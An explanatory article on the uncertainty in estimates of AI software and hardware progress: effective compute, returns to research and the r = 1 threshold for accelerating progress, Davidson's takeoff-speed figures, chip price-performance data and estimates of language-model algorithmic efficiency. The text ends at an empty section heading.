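# Uncertainty in measures of AI software progress, and what it does to forecasts

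## What counts as the output of software research in a model of AI progress?

Developers train an AI system by running a learning procedure over a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this procedure takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training compute generally produces a more capable system. Better algorithms, data and training methods also improve capability, by letting developers get more from the same number of operations. Models of AI progress therefore include both hardware research, which makes operations cheaper, and software research, which increases the capability developers get from each operation.

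Hardware progress is easier to observe than software progress. Anyone can look up a chip's speed and price, but an improvement in training methods has neither, and published estimates of how fast software improves differ by an order of magnitude or more. Tom Davidson drew this contrast for AI forecasting in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depended on how hardware and software respond to research. Davidson fitted the same economic model to both, but warned that the software data were "significantly more uncertain, especially the output data".

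### Effective compute

To put hardware and software on one scale, Davidson used a quantity called effective compute: training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much less training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability than with the software of a reference year. In an example from the summary that Open Philanthropy published, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Software efficiency is then 10, and a training run of a given physical size counts as ten times larger. Training compute is itself the money spent on a run multiplied by price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. That gives three factors:

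effective compute = spending × price-performance × software efficiency

The last factor can be shown on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability on the vertical axis. With the software of a given year, capability rises with compute along a line. In a 2026 newsletter post, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes software progress as a shift of that line to the left. A developer can then reach the old capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the efficiency gain. This assumes that the lines are parallel, so that an innovation saves the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. There are reasons to doubt this assumption.

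The definition covers more than algorithms, because cleaner training data, or training data generated by other models, also shifts the line. This is why Epoch AI considers the common name "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer. The definition leaves out improvements that make a finished model cheaper to run, which also matter and are discussed below.

### Growth rates and how to convert them

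Effective compute is the product of the three factors. If a developer doubles spending on a run, buys chips with 1.5 times the price-performance and uses software that is three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. The factors' growth rates add, provided they are continuous rates, meaning that a quantity with growth rate g multiplies by e^g each year, where e is about 2.718.

Davidson gives an example in which spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and price-performance and software efficiency at 40% each. Effective compute therefore grows at the sum of these rates, 110% a year. Over one year, spending rises 1.35-fold and the other two factors 1.49-fold each, so effective compute roughly triples (1.35 × 1.49 × 1.49 ≈ e^1.1 ≈ 3.0). At that rate, it grows a millionfold in about 12.6 years. Adding the year-on-year increases instead (35%, 49% and 49%) would give 133%,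 which is less than the actual increase of 200%.

Papers report software progress as the time in which the compute requirement halves, as a multiple per year, or as a percentage. These can be compared by converting them to continuous rates. A halving time of T years is a rate of ln 2 / T, or 0.693 / T, and a gain of m times per year is a rate of ln m.

| Time for the compute requirement to halve | Efficiency gain per year | Continuous growth rate |
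|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 35% |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 52% |
| 12 months | 2× | 69% |
| 7.6 months | 3× | 110% |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 230% |

Percentages cause most of the confusion. A trend with a 16-month halving time can be reported as a continuous rate of 52% or a year-on-year rise of 68%. Multiples also mislead, because they exaggerate differences in the growth rates that models use. The growth rate for 10× a year (2.30) is only about twice the rate for 3× a year (1.10). That difference still matters, since the millionfold rise in Davidson's example takes 7.7 years if software grows at 3× a year instead of 40%, and 4.6 years if it grows at 10×.

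### From research effort to software efficiency

A trend line is enough for extrapolation. It cannot tell a forecaster what would happen if the number of researchers doubled, or if AI systems began to do the research. For that the model needs a relation between research input (money, people or their equivalent) and research output. Most work on AI borrows one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit it to data, write it as follows:

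(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is the output measure, in this case software efficiency, and I is the research input at a given moment. The left-hand side is the continuous growth rate of A. On the right, λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling the workforce less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder progress becomes as A rises. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same workforce produces. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall scale.

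The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. If A and I both grow at steady exponential rates, the left-hand side is constant, so the right-hand side must be too. The slowdown from rising A must then exactly offset the speedup from rising I, which means β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. So r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. Erdil and colleagues call this division the naive method of estimating r and consider it good enough for rough calculations.

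There is a plainer reading: each time cumulative research input doubles, output doubles r times. This is easiest to see when λ is 1. Solving the equation then makes A proportional to all the research done so far, raised to the power 1/β, which is r. Doubling the total multiplies A by 2^r. If r is 2, software efficiency quadruples; if r is 0.5, it rises by about 41%. (When λ is not 1, the reading still holds for an input that grows exponentially.)

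Ideas get harder to find even when r is high. Davidson points out that each doubling of output takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. At r = 1 each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, and at r = 2 it still takes 1.41 times as much. Historically, a growing research workforce has supplied the extra effort.

### Why r = 1 is a threshold

The value r = 1 is important in one model, where AI systems do all the software research and run on a fixed stock of chips. In this model, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips supply twice as much research labour. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as much labour is available to do it. With λ again at 1, the next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

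At r = 1 the two effects cancel and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. At r = 2 each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third 6. At r = 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes 24 and the third 48. Progress never stops in this last case, but it keeps slowing unless someone adds chips.

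The shrinking intervals in the r = 2 case add up to about 41 months, at which point the equation gives an infinite level of software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual claim is only that such a curve might fit for a while, over a large range of capabilities, before some limit takes hold. Near such a limit, r must fall below 1.

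The model replaces I with kA, where k is a constant, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r greater than 1. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, while the speed of the acceleration depends on their difference. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, in which each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

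Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the same threshold from elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another). They add up every path by which a higher A affects the pace of new improvements, dA/dt. In the fully automated case, the only two paths are the existing stock of software, which contributes 1 − β, and the larger AI workforce, which contributes λ. Growth fizzles out if the total is below 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and becomes what they call self-sustaining acceleration if it is above 1. The sum 1 + λ − β exceeds 1 under the same condition as before. Ord, however, calls this sum r. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns to research as defined here are 2, while Ord's r is 1.5, so a value from one paper cannot be used directly in the other's equations.

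This way of counting also shows how much the threshold depends on the feedback loop. With a fixed human workforce, the second path disappears, and growth accelerates only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Computer chips have had an r well above 1 for decades without explosive growth, because cheaper chips did not by themselves do chip research. The critical value also isn't 1 in every model with a loop. Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which production pays for capital and capital drives research. Growth in that economy is explosive when r plus capital's exponent in the production function exceeds 1, so an r below 1 can be enough.

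The simplest model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and the supply of data. A shortage of either could hold back software progress even with r above 1. Still, so much effort has gone into estimating r because a modest error can move it across the threshold of 1, which changes the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress, or the reverse.

### Observed and latent output

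So far, A has been treated as a number that someone could look up, which is nearly true for hardware. An analyst takes the operations per second from a chip's specification, multiplies by an assumed working life (two years in the hardware series that Davidson used), and divides by the price. Analysts still have to make choices, such as which chips to include and what working life to assume, but the figures they use are on record, so two analysts who disagree can find out why.

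Software efficiency is a latent quantity, meaning that researchers cannot observe it and have to infer it through a model. It is defined by how much compute the software of a reference year would have needed to match a given system. Measuring this directly for a leading AI system would require training an equally capable system with outdated methods, at many times the cost. Researchers instead estimate it from systems that others have trained, using what is known about their training compute, capabilities and release dates. Their estimates depend on the model they use to relate these three variables.

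The choice of model can make a large difference to estimates of a latent quantity. Erdil and colleagues compare software efficiency with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, which is latent in the same sense. One estimate is that China's productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004. Another estimate for the same years, based on a different series for China's real output, is around zero.

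Progress is easier to measure in some other software. Stockfish, a chess program with public code, received frequent updates between 2013 and 2024. Its old versions still run, so a researcher can test how much less compute a newer one needs to reach the same playing strength. Chess has a single, stable measure of skill, and rerunning a version takes little compute. Large AI models have neither advantage. They do many things, and an innovation may save a great deal of compute on one task and little on another.

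The law of motion suits a quantity that grows exponentially when research input does. A score out of 100 on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) cannot keep doubling, so it cannot serve as A. Analysts have to convert scores into compute saved, which requires another assumption about how scores rise with compute.

It is also unsettled whether A should measure efficiency in running models or in training them. The feedback loop needs a measure of how much research labour a stock of chips can supply. Running efficiency corresponds to this most directly, because halving the compute each AI researcher uses lets twice as many work. Existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, and gains in that produce a more capable system rather than more systems. For their calculation, Chan and colleagues assume that these gains increase the effective workforce proportionally, an assumption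 they call potentially questionable. A thousand mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one, in which case a gain in capability is worth more than the assumption implies. They write that A should in principle capture both kinds of improvement, but nobody has yet worked out how to weigh one against the other.

Davidson's ideal measurement for forecasting was a series of reliable yearly estimates of the compute needed to train an AI that could do virtually all cognitive tasks. No such series exists, because nobody has trained such a system and its requirements can only be guessed. The best substitute Davidson knew of was the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a particular benchmark, which tracks progress on a task that researchers had already learned to do and had good reason to optimise.

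## How do the hardware and software estimates compare when the same method is used on both?

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated the returns to research for both chips and AI software by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input. This gave 5.2 for chips and about 2.5 for software, but Davidson then cut the software estimate to 1.25. With returns of 5.2 and 1.25, doubling all the research done so far in each field lets a dollar buy about 37 times as much computation but makes software only 2.4 times as efficient.

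The gap is less certain than these figures suggest. The chip estimate uses better data, particularly for output. But the two calculations differ in one step, and the final software figure depends as much on a judgement as on any measurement.

### The hardware calculation

Davidson measured output as price-performance in FLOP per dollar and input as cumulative, inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research and development (R&D). Growth rates here are continuous unless otherwise noted.

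| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative R&D | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs) | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

The last row covers only graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train most AI models. Davidson used its value as the central estimate.

Either chip research became less productive after 2008, which lowered r, or the price-performance figures for those years are inaccurate. Slower growth in research spending does not explain the fall in r, because the method already allows for it. If r had stayed at 7.1, cumulative R&D growth of 5.4% would have raised price-performance by 38% a year between 2008 and 2018, but the measured rate was 23%. Davidson's model assumes that r will fall further, towards zero, as chips approach physical limits.

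### The software calculation

For software output, Davidson used *AI and Efficiency*, a 2020 OpenAI analysis. It tracks progress on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images used to test image recognition. A neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Over the following years, the compute needed to match its performance halved every 16 months, so software efficiency grew at a rate of 52% a year.

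The input figure came from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who used a count of paper authors in three subfields of machine learning as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Besiroglu weighted each author by the average salary of scientists in their country. Adjusted for inflation, research input between 2012 and 2020 grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in natural language processing and 42% in work on graphs (networks of connected items). ImageNet belongs to computer vision, so Davidson divided 52% by 20%. The result is 2.6, rounded to 2.5 in the report.

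On these figures, software efficiency grew almost twice as fast as the price-performance of GPUs. Software still has the lower r because its research input grew nearly four times as fast as hardware's. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the author counts, which Davidson had doubts about. Someone who puts their name on one paper a year is not a full-time researcher. Weighting by national salaries also misses differences within a country, where many of the newcomers to a growing field are young. Davidson suspected that input grew more slowly than the counts implied, which would make r higher.

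### Annual and cumulative input

The hardware calculation divides by the growth rate of cumulative R&D spending, while the software calculation divides by the growth rate of annual input. Cumulative and annual input grow at the same rate only if annual input has grown at a steady rate for a long time, which is not clearly true of either field.

Annual spending on chip research once grew by about 10% a year and has recently grown by about 4%. The cumulative total still reflects the earlier growth, so it rises faster than annual spending. Dividing the 28% growth in GPU price-performance by 4% instead of 5.4% would give an r of 7.

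Annual input to AI software probably began growing faster around 2012, so the cumulative total would have risen more slowly than annual input. If annual input to computer vision grew by 10% a year before 2012 and by 20% a year for the next eight years, the cumulative total would have grown by an average of 13.6% a year over those eight years, and r would be 3.8 instead of 2.6. If the earlier growth rate was 5%, the cumulative total would have grown by 8.6% a year and r would be 6.0, which is above the figure for GPUs.

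Nobody has measured the earlier growth rate, so these are only illustrations. Davidson knew of the problem and cited it as another reason to think the relevant input growth was lower than the author counts suggested, but still divided by 20%. Measuring input cumulatively in both fields would raise the software estimate, perhaps enough to close the gap with hardware.

The distinction also affects forecasts. Davidson expected spending on chip research to grow by 17% a year once governments and companies recognised what AI could do for the economy. With r at 5.2, price-performance would then grow by 88% a year, but only once the cumulative total was also growing by 17% a year, which would take more than ten years.

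### From one benchmark to general AI

ImageNet is only a substitute for the measure Davidson wanted, the compute needed to train AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks. Davidson assumed that software reduces this requirement about half as fast as it reduces the compute needed for ImageNet, which halves r to 1.25.

The discount came from *Bio Anchors*, an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the compute needed to train such systems partly by comparison with animal brains. Cotra pointed out that researchers working on ImageNet have "strong feedback loops". They can train a model and see at once from its score whether a change has helped. Nobody can do this for a kind of AI that does not yet exist, so Cotra expected slower progress and replaced the halving time of 16 months with one of two to three years.

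Selection is another reason to discount the measured gains. Analysts can measure efficiency gains only where a stable benchmark exists and a series of models reach the same score, and these may be the areas where progress is fastest. Davidson believed that other benchmarks showed gains similar to ImageNet's or faster, with efficiency doubling every one to two years, but adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not correct any selection bias.

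The argument against the discount is that some innovations save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In a toy example from Davidson, one algorithm needs 10 × D^1.2 operations to learn from D data points, and another needs 1,000 × D^0.8. With 1,000 data points, the second algorithm takes about six times as much compute as the first. The two need the same amount at 100,000 data points, and at 10 billion the second needs only a hundredth as much. A benchmark that researchers can pass with small models would miss most of this gain. Training general AI would probably take far more compute than any ImageNet model, so the compute it requires could be falling faster than the benchmark shows.

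Both arguments are plausible, but neither is quantified. The factor of two is Cotra's judgement, and it changes r more than the choice of period does for hardware, where the highest estimate is 1.65 times the lowest. Applying it only to output is also inconsistent. If the aim is to estimate average progress across AI, research input should be an average too. Dividing the halved output growth of 26% by the mean input growth of 33% across Besiroglu's three subfields gives an r of 0.8, which is below the threshold at which software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Using cumulative input would raise r again.

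There is no comparable step for chips. An operation in a training run costs the same whether the model is learning to label photographs or to write software, so growth in FLOP per dollar can go directly into the formula for effective compute.

### Davidson's other software estimates

In an appendix, Davidson estimated r again for a future in which AI systems do all the software research on a fixed stock of chips and can improve only how efficiently they run. Output is then measured by the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. *AI and Efficiency* also reports that this requirement fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. Computer vision research grew by 19% a year over the same period, which gives an r of 2.9.

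Davidson considered four reasons why r might be lower by the time such systems exist:

- Research on ImageNet may have grown faster than computer vision as a whole. Assuming 25% growth in cumulative input reduces r to 2.2.
- Models began to use much more compute in 2012, which may have opened up easy savings. Davidson made no reduction for this, because general AI will probably also use more compute than any system before it.
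- Before 2012, compute was a small part of a project's cost and researchers had little reason to save it. Treating a quarter of the later gains as a one-off reduces r to 1.7.
- Software must eventually reach a limit of efficiency. Davidson guessed that r would have fallen a third of the way to zero by then, which leaves 1.1.

Davidson also tried two other sources. In a study of the computational limits of deep learning, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that three years of better algorithms for image models were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. Yash Sherry and Thompson surveyed a wide range of algorithms, most from outside machine learning. The reasons specific to ImageNet do not apply to that survey, so Davidson reduced its r only by the third that allows for a limit to efficiency.

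| Output data | Output growth | Input growth | r today | r when AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, compute to run a model | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Image models (Thompson and colleagues) | 77% | 19% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| General algorithms, problems of size 1 billion | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| General algorithms, problems of size 1 million | 14% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows come from the same survey and differ only in the size of the problem the algorithm has to solve, yet one is above 1 and the other is below it. Davidson knew of no principled way to choose that size. The survey's averages also cover a wide range of rates. Just under half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved more than elevenfold a year.

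All four calculations leave out improvements that make AI more capable instead of cheaper to run. Davidson thought these could matter more, and found some support in a 2013 study by Katja Grace of progress in six areas of computing. In many of them, better algorithms had contributed about as much as better hardware. If research input had grown equally fast in both, software would have the same r as chips, or about 7 on the long-run figures. Davidson had no data to support the assumption about input, called the approach "extremely hacky", and reduced the result to about 2.5.

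### What makes the chip record stronger

Because the hardware series is long, errors in individual figures have little effect on its growth rate. At 53% a year, price-performance rose roughly a hundred-billion-fold between 1970 and 2018. If the 2018 figure were wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate would change by only 1.4 percentage points a year and r by about 0.2. The same error in an eight-year software series would change the growth rate by 8.7 points.

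Shorter hardware series lose much of this advantage. Davidson read the long-run price-performance figures for 1970, 2008 and 2018 off an existing chart, so the value of 4.3 for the last decade depends on only two data points. Doubling the 2018 figure would raise that value to about 5.5.

The GPU estimate draws on more data. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. If the input data are right, this interval puts r between 4.7 and 5.7. The choice of chips makes a larger difference. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, which would give an r of 6.2, and every 2.95 years among the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month, which would give an r of 4.4.

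Analysts can also check each other's hardware estimates. Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 180 AI chips, with speeds taken from manufacturers' datasheets and release prices from news reports and price archives. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPU price-performance ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and some of the reasons for the spread are known. One estimate used only nine data points. Another, by the Median Group, a research organisation, contained errors, which the group corrected after Epoch AI found them.

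A 32-bit operation is also the same in 2008 and 2018. The ImageNet score is just as stable, but its relevance changes. Matching AlexNet was a research goal in 2012, but by the end of the decade it was routine, and the compute it required was less informative about the frontier of AI.

The latest figures show faster progress than the GPU trend that Davidson used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, puts year-on-year growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The 49% figure is equal to a continuous rate of 40%. To calculate it, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars.

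Three years is a short period for measuring chips, which improve in generations. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's new Blackwell chips. But growth over a longer period was also about 40% a year. NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. If cumulative R&D were still growing by 5.4% a year, r for chips would now be 7.4. Cumulative R&D has probably grown faster than that, since companies have been spending heavily on AI chips, so the true r is likely to be lower.

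### Faults in the hardware output data

To calculate price-performance, analysts have to choose a measure of performance and a price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of performance measure matters. It uses data on 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 to estimate year-on-year growth in several measures of performance per dollar. The last column below converts these estimates into values of r, using Davidson's figure of 5.4% for the growth of cumulative R&D.

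| Performance measure | Growth per dollar, year on year | Continuous rate | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 41% | 34% | 6.3 |
| 32-bit operations per second | 31% | 27% | 5.0 |
| Memory size | 9% | 9% | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8% | 8% | 1.4 |

These values are rough, and a little low, because Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation. When chips are measured by memory bandwidth, as in the last row, the returns to chip research look much like Davidson's final estimate for software. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processing units. When a program needs data faster than the memory can deliver it, the processing units sit idle, and extra operations per second don't help. Most AI workloads need both operations and bandwidth, so the appropriate figure lies between the extremes, and where it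 falls depends on the model and how developers run it.

Number formats cause a different problem for measuring hardware progress. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and below. NVIDIA has advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing from 2016 to 2024, but this compares 16-bit operations on the older chip with 4-bit operations on the newer one. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the number of bits cannot keep falling, so the trend should not be used to predict future gains. Epoch AI avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, so that halving the bits and doubling the speed counts as no gain. This may be too strict, since a developer who learns to train with 8-bit numbers does get more from each dollar. Part of that gain comes from the chip and part from better training methods, so a model of AI progress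 has to avoid counting it under both hardware and software.

Manufacturers' speeds are also theoretical maximums. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA calculates them at a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. The speed that developers achieve also depends on software, networking and the design of the whole system. This affects the growth rate only if the fraction of the maximum that developers achieve changes over time. For example, a fall from 50% to 30% over ten years would make the manufacturers' figures overstate growth by about 5 percentage points a year, enough to reduce the GPU estimate of r from 5.2 to about 4.2.

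Prices are harder to find than speeds. NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its most powerful chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar analysis for lack of a reliable price. Epoch AI assigns one representative price to each type of chip, except for NVIDIA's H100, whose estimated price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. This method misses later discounts on other chips and excludes the rental market, where many developers get their computing power. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings.

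A chip's price also depends on the seller and on demand. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for their chips Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its profit margin. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e appears to offer two and a half times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. An outside customer would probably not get as good a deal.

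Trade policy can also affect the average price-performance of AI chips. NVIDIA designed the H20 mainly for export under American restrictions, and it offers only about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025, which lowered the average even though the technology had not become any worse. Rising prices have the same effect when demand exceeds supply. Davidson's model leaves out price rises caused by a surge in demand and treats FLOP per dollar as if it meant FLOP per chip.

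These faults can shift the growth rate by several percentage points, and the choice between operations and bandwidth can shift it by far more. But they concern measurable quantities, and an analyst with access to invoices and system logs could resolve most of them, unlike the extrapolation from ImageNet to general AI.

### Faults in the hardware input data

The research side of the hardware estimate is weaker than the output side. Davidson took the spending figures from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), an economics paper on research productivity. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

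Their result is a rough check on Davidson's. Transistor density has grown by about 35% a year. If research effort rose 18-fold over some 45 years, it grew by 6.4% a year, and r comes to about 5.4. This is close to the value for GPUs, despite the different measure of output. Both estimates draw on the same record of research spending, however, so this does not independently check the input data.

According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, Bloom and colleagues built that record by compiling R&D spending from dozens of semiconductor firms and converting it into a number of researchers, using the salary of a highly skilled worker. There are several versions of the series, and Davidson chose a narrow one, based on patents, that includes equipment makers. Davidson also had to extend it beyond 2015 by assuming that recent growth had continued, so the input for the last years of the GPU period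 is an extrapolation.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that economists should never use total factor productivity as a measure of innovation. Bloom and his co-authors responded in an appendix to the essay. This objection does not affect the evidence on chips, where output is a physical quantity. The part of the Moore's law estimate that is open to criticism is the count of research effort. The blog Nintil defends Bloom et al. on this point, arguing that the result is the same whichever measure of R&D one chooses.

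That may be true of the general finding that research productivity has fallen, since an 18-fold rise in effort leaves a lot of room for error. The value of r is more sensitive to errors in the series. If the series missed half of the research done in the early 1970s, effort rose only ninefold and r is about 7.2. If it misses half of today's research, effort rose 36-fold and r is about 4.4. An undercount of the same proportion in every year would not change r.

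The choice of which research to count creates a larger uncertainty. Davidson used the whole semiconductor industry, which spends about $80 billion a year. Progress in chips also depends on materials science and on electronics more broadly, which would justify a figure several times higher. A narrower definition would include only the design of chips for AI. NVIDIA's R&D spending grew by 14% a year between 2005 and 2021, and if this were the relevant input, r for GPUs would be 2.0 instead of 5.2. That calculation omits manufacturing improvements by NVIDIA's suppliers, without which its chips would have improved much less. But changing only the measure of research input brings the hardware estimate below the 2.6 that Davidson first obtained for software.

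Davidson thought that the right definition depends on the length of the forecast. Over a few years, engineers can gain a lot by adapting existing manufacturing processes to AI, so the narrow measure is more relevant. Over decades, progress may require entirely new kinds of computing, which would draw on a much wider range of research. A model that uses a single measure between the two may therefore underestimate hardware progress in the near term and overestimate it later.

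## How is software progress measured, and how far apart are the results?

Davidson's software estimate came mainly from one image-recognition benchmark. Researchers have since estimated software progress in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Their central estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from about 3× to nearly 60×.

These estimates are observational, meaning researchers infer them from existing models. Newer models tend to have both better software and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each. The five methods below differ mainly in how they separate the two.

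Most of the compute figures cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. They usually leave out post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour and reasoning, because developers publish little about it. The models' test scores, though, reflect both pre-training and post-training.

### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score

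The simplest method is to choose a score, find the first model that reached it, and track the models that later reached it with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses this method for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, with compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

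Scher set thresholds at every five points on the index, from 5 to 65. For each threshold, Scher kept only the record-setters, the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had. Scher then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates, and the slope gives a rate of progress. Twelve thresholds had the two or more record-setters needed to fit a line.

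The rates differ enormously between thresholds. At 50 points, the compute requirement fell 2.1× a year, but that rate is based on only two models, released five weeks apart. At 45 points, it fell about 30,000× a year, based on six models released within seven months. The median of the twelve rates is 16× a year, so the requirement halves about every three months. Scher also averaged the slopes on the logarithmic scale, with weights chosen by judgement, and got 57× a year. Leaving out the 45-point threshold would reduce that average to about 25×, and weighting all twelve thresholds equally would give 30×.

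As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and scored higher, although Alibaba had trained it with about a tenth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall by a factor of 40 in a year. The newer model costs more to use, though, which offsets some of the savings in training. Each token (a word or piece of a word) costs about the same, but the model writes many more of them because it reasons at length before it answers.

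Scher calls the result catch-up progress, meaning how quickly followers can match a capability that someone has already reached. Unlike the leader, followers know that the capability is achievable and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Modeling takeoff speeds requires estimating how much further the leading developers could get with the same compute and better software. Catch-up progress could be faster than progress by these developers, though Scher is not certain that it is.

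Taking other studies into account, Scher estimated catch-up progress at 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, published the summary.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's errors shrink as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a well-known law of this kind and added a time trend. They measured errors by the loss, a number that is lower when a model is better at predicting the next word of a text. In a simplified form, the law is

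L = a/N^p + b/D^q

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. The researchers estimate the constants a, b, p and q from data. The original law has a further constant for errors that no model can avoid, but Ho and colleagues generally left it out because their data gave a poor estimate of it.

They then assumed that better software has the same effect as a larger model and more data. In the formula, N becomes N × e^(gt) and D becomes D × e^(ht), where t is the number of years since a reference date. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2016 model with the same N and D, they attribute the difference to g and h. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so software efficiency grows at the rate g + h. If g + h is 1.04, for example, the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months,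 or falls 2.8-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues collected data from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They found the necessary information for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, including a score on at least one of three standard collections of text. They tried about 90 variants of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the scores of models left out of the fit.

The paper's headline figure has stayed at about eight months, but the interval in the abstract is much wider in the NeurIPS version than in the first version.

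| Time for the compute requirement to halve | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several formulas combined | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (95% interval 1.7 to 22.5) |
| Interval in the abstract | 5 to 14 months | 2 to 22 months |

As yearly multiples, the abstract's interval widened from 1.8×–5.3× to 1.5×–64×. This is mostly because the first abstract used the preferred formula alone, while the conference abstract used the spread across formulas, which had been wide from the start. Updated data widened that spread further. The conference abstract gives 2 to 22 months as a 90% interval, while the main text gives almost the same range as a 95% interval. Ho and colleagues doubt the fastest rates in the conference abstract's range and say they include them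 for transparency.

The interval is wide partly because researchers introduced better algorithms and larger models over the same years, so much of the improvement can be attributed to either one. The long-run trend implies that better software was worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison within the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Such a gain would be hard to find in any case, because it would require an early model trained with an enormous amount of compute.

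### Joining benchmarks into one index

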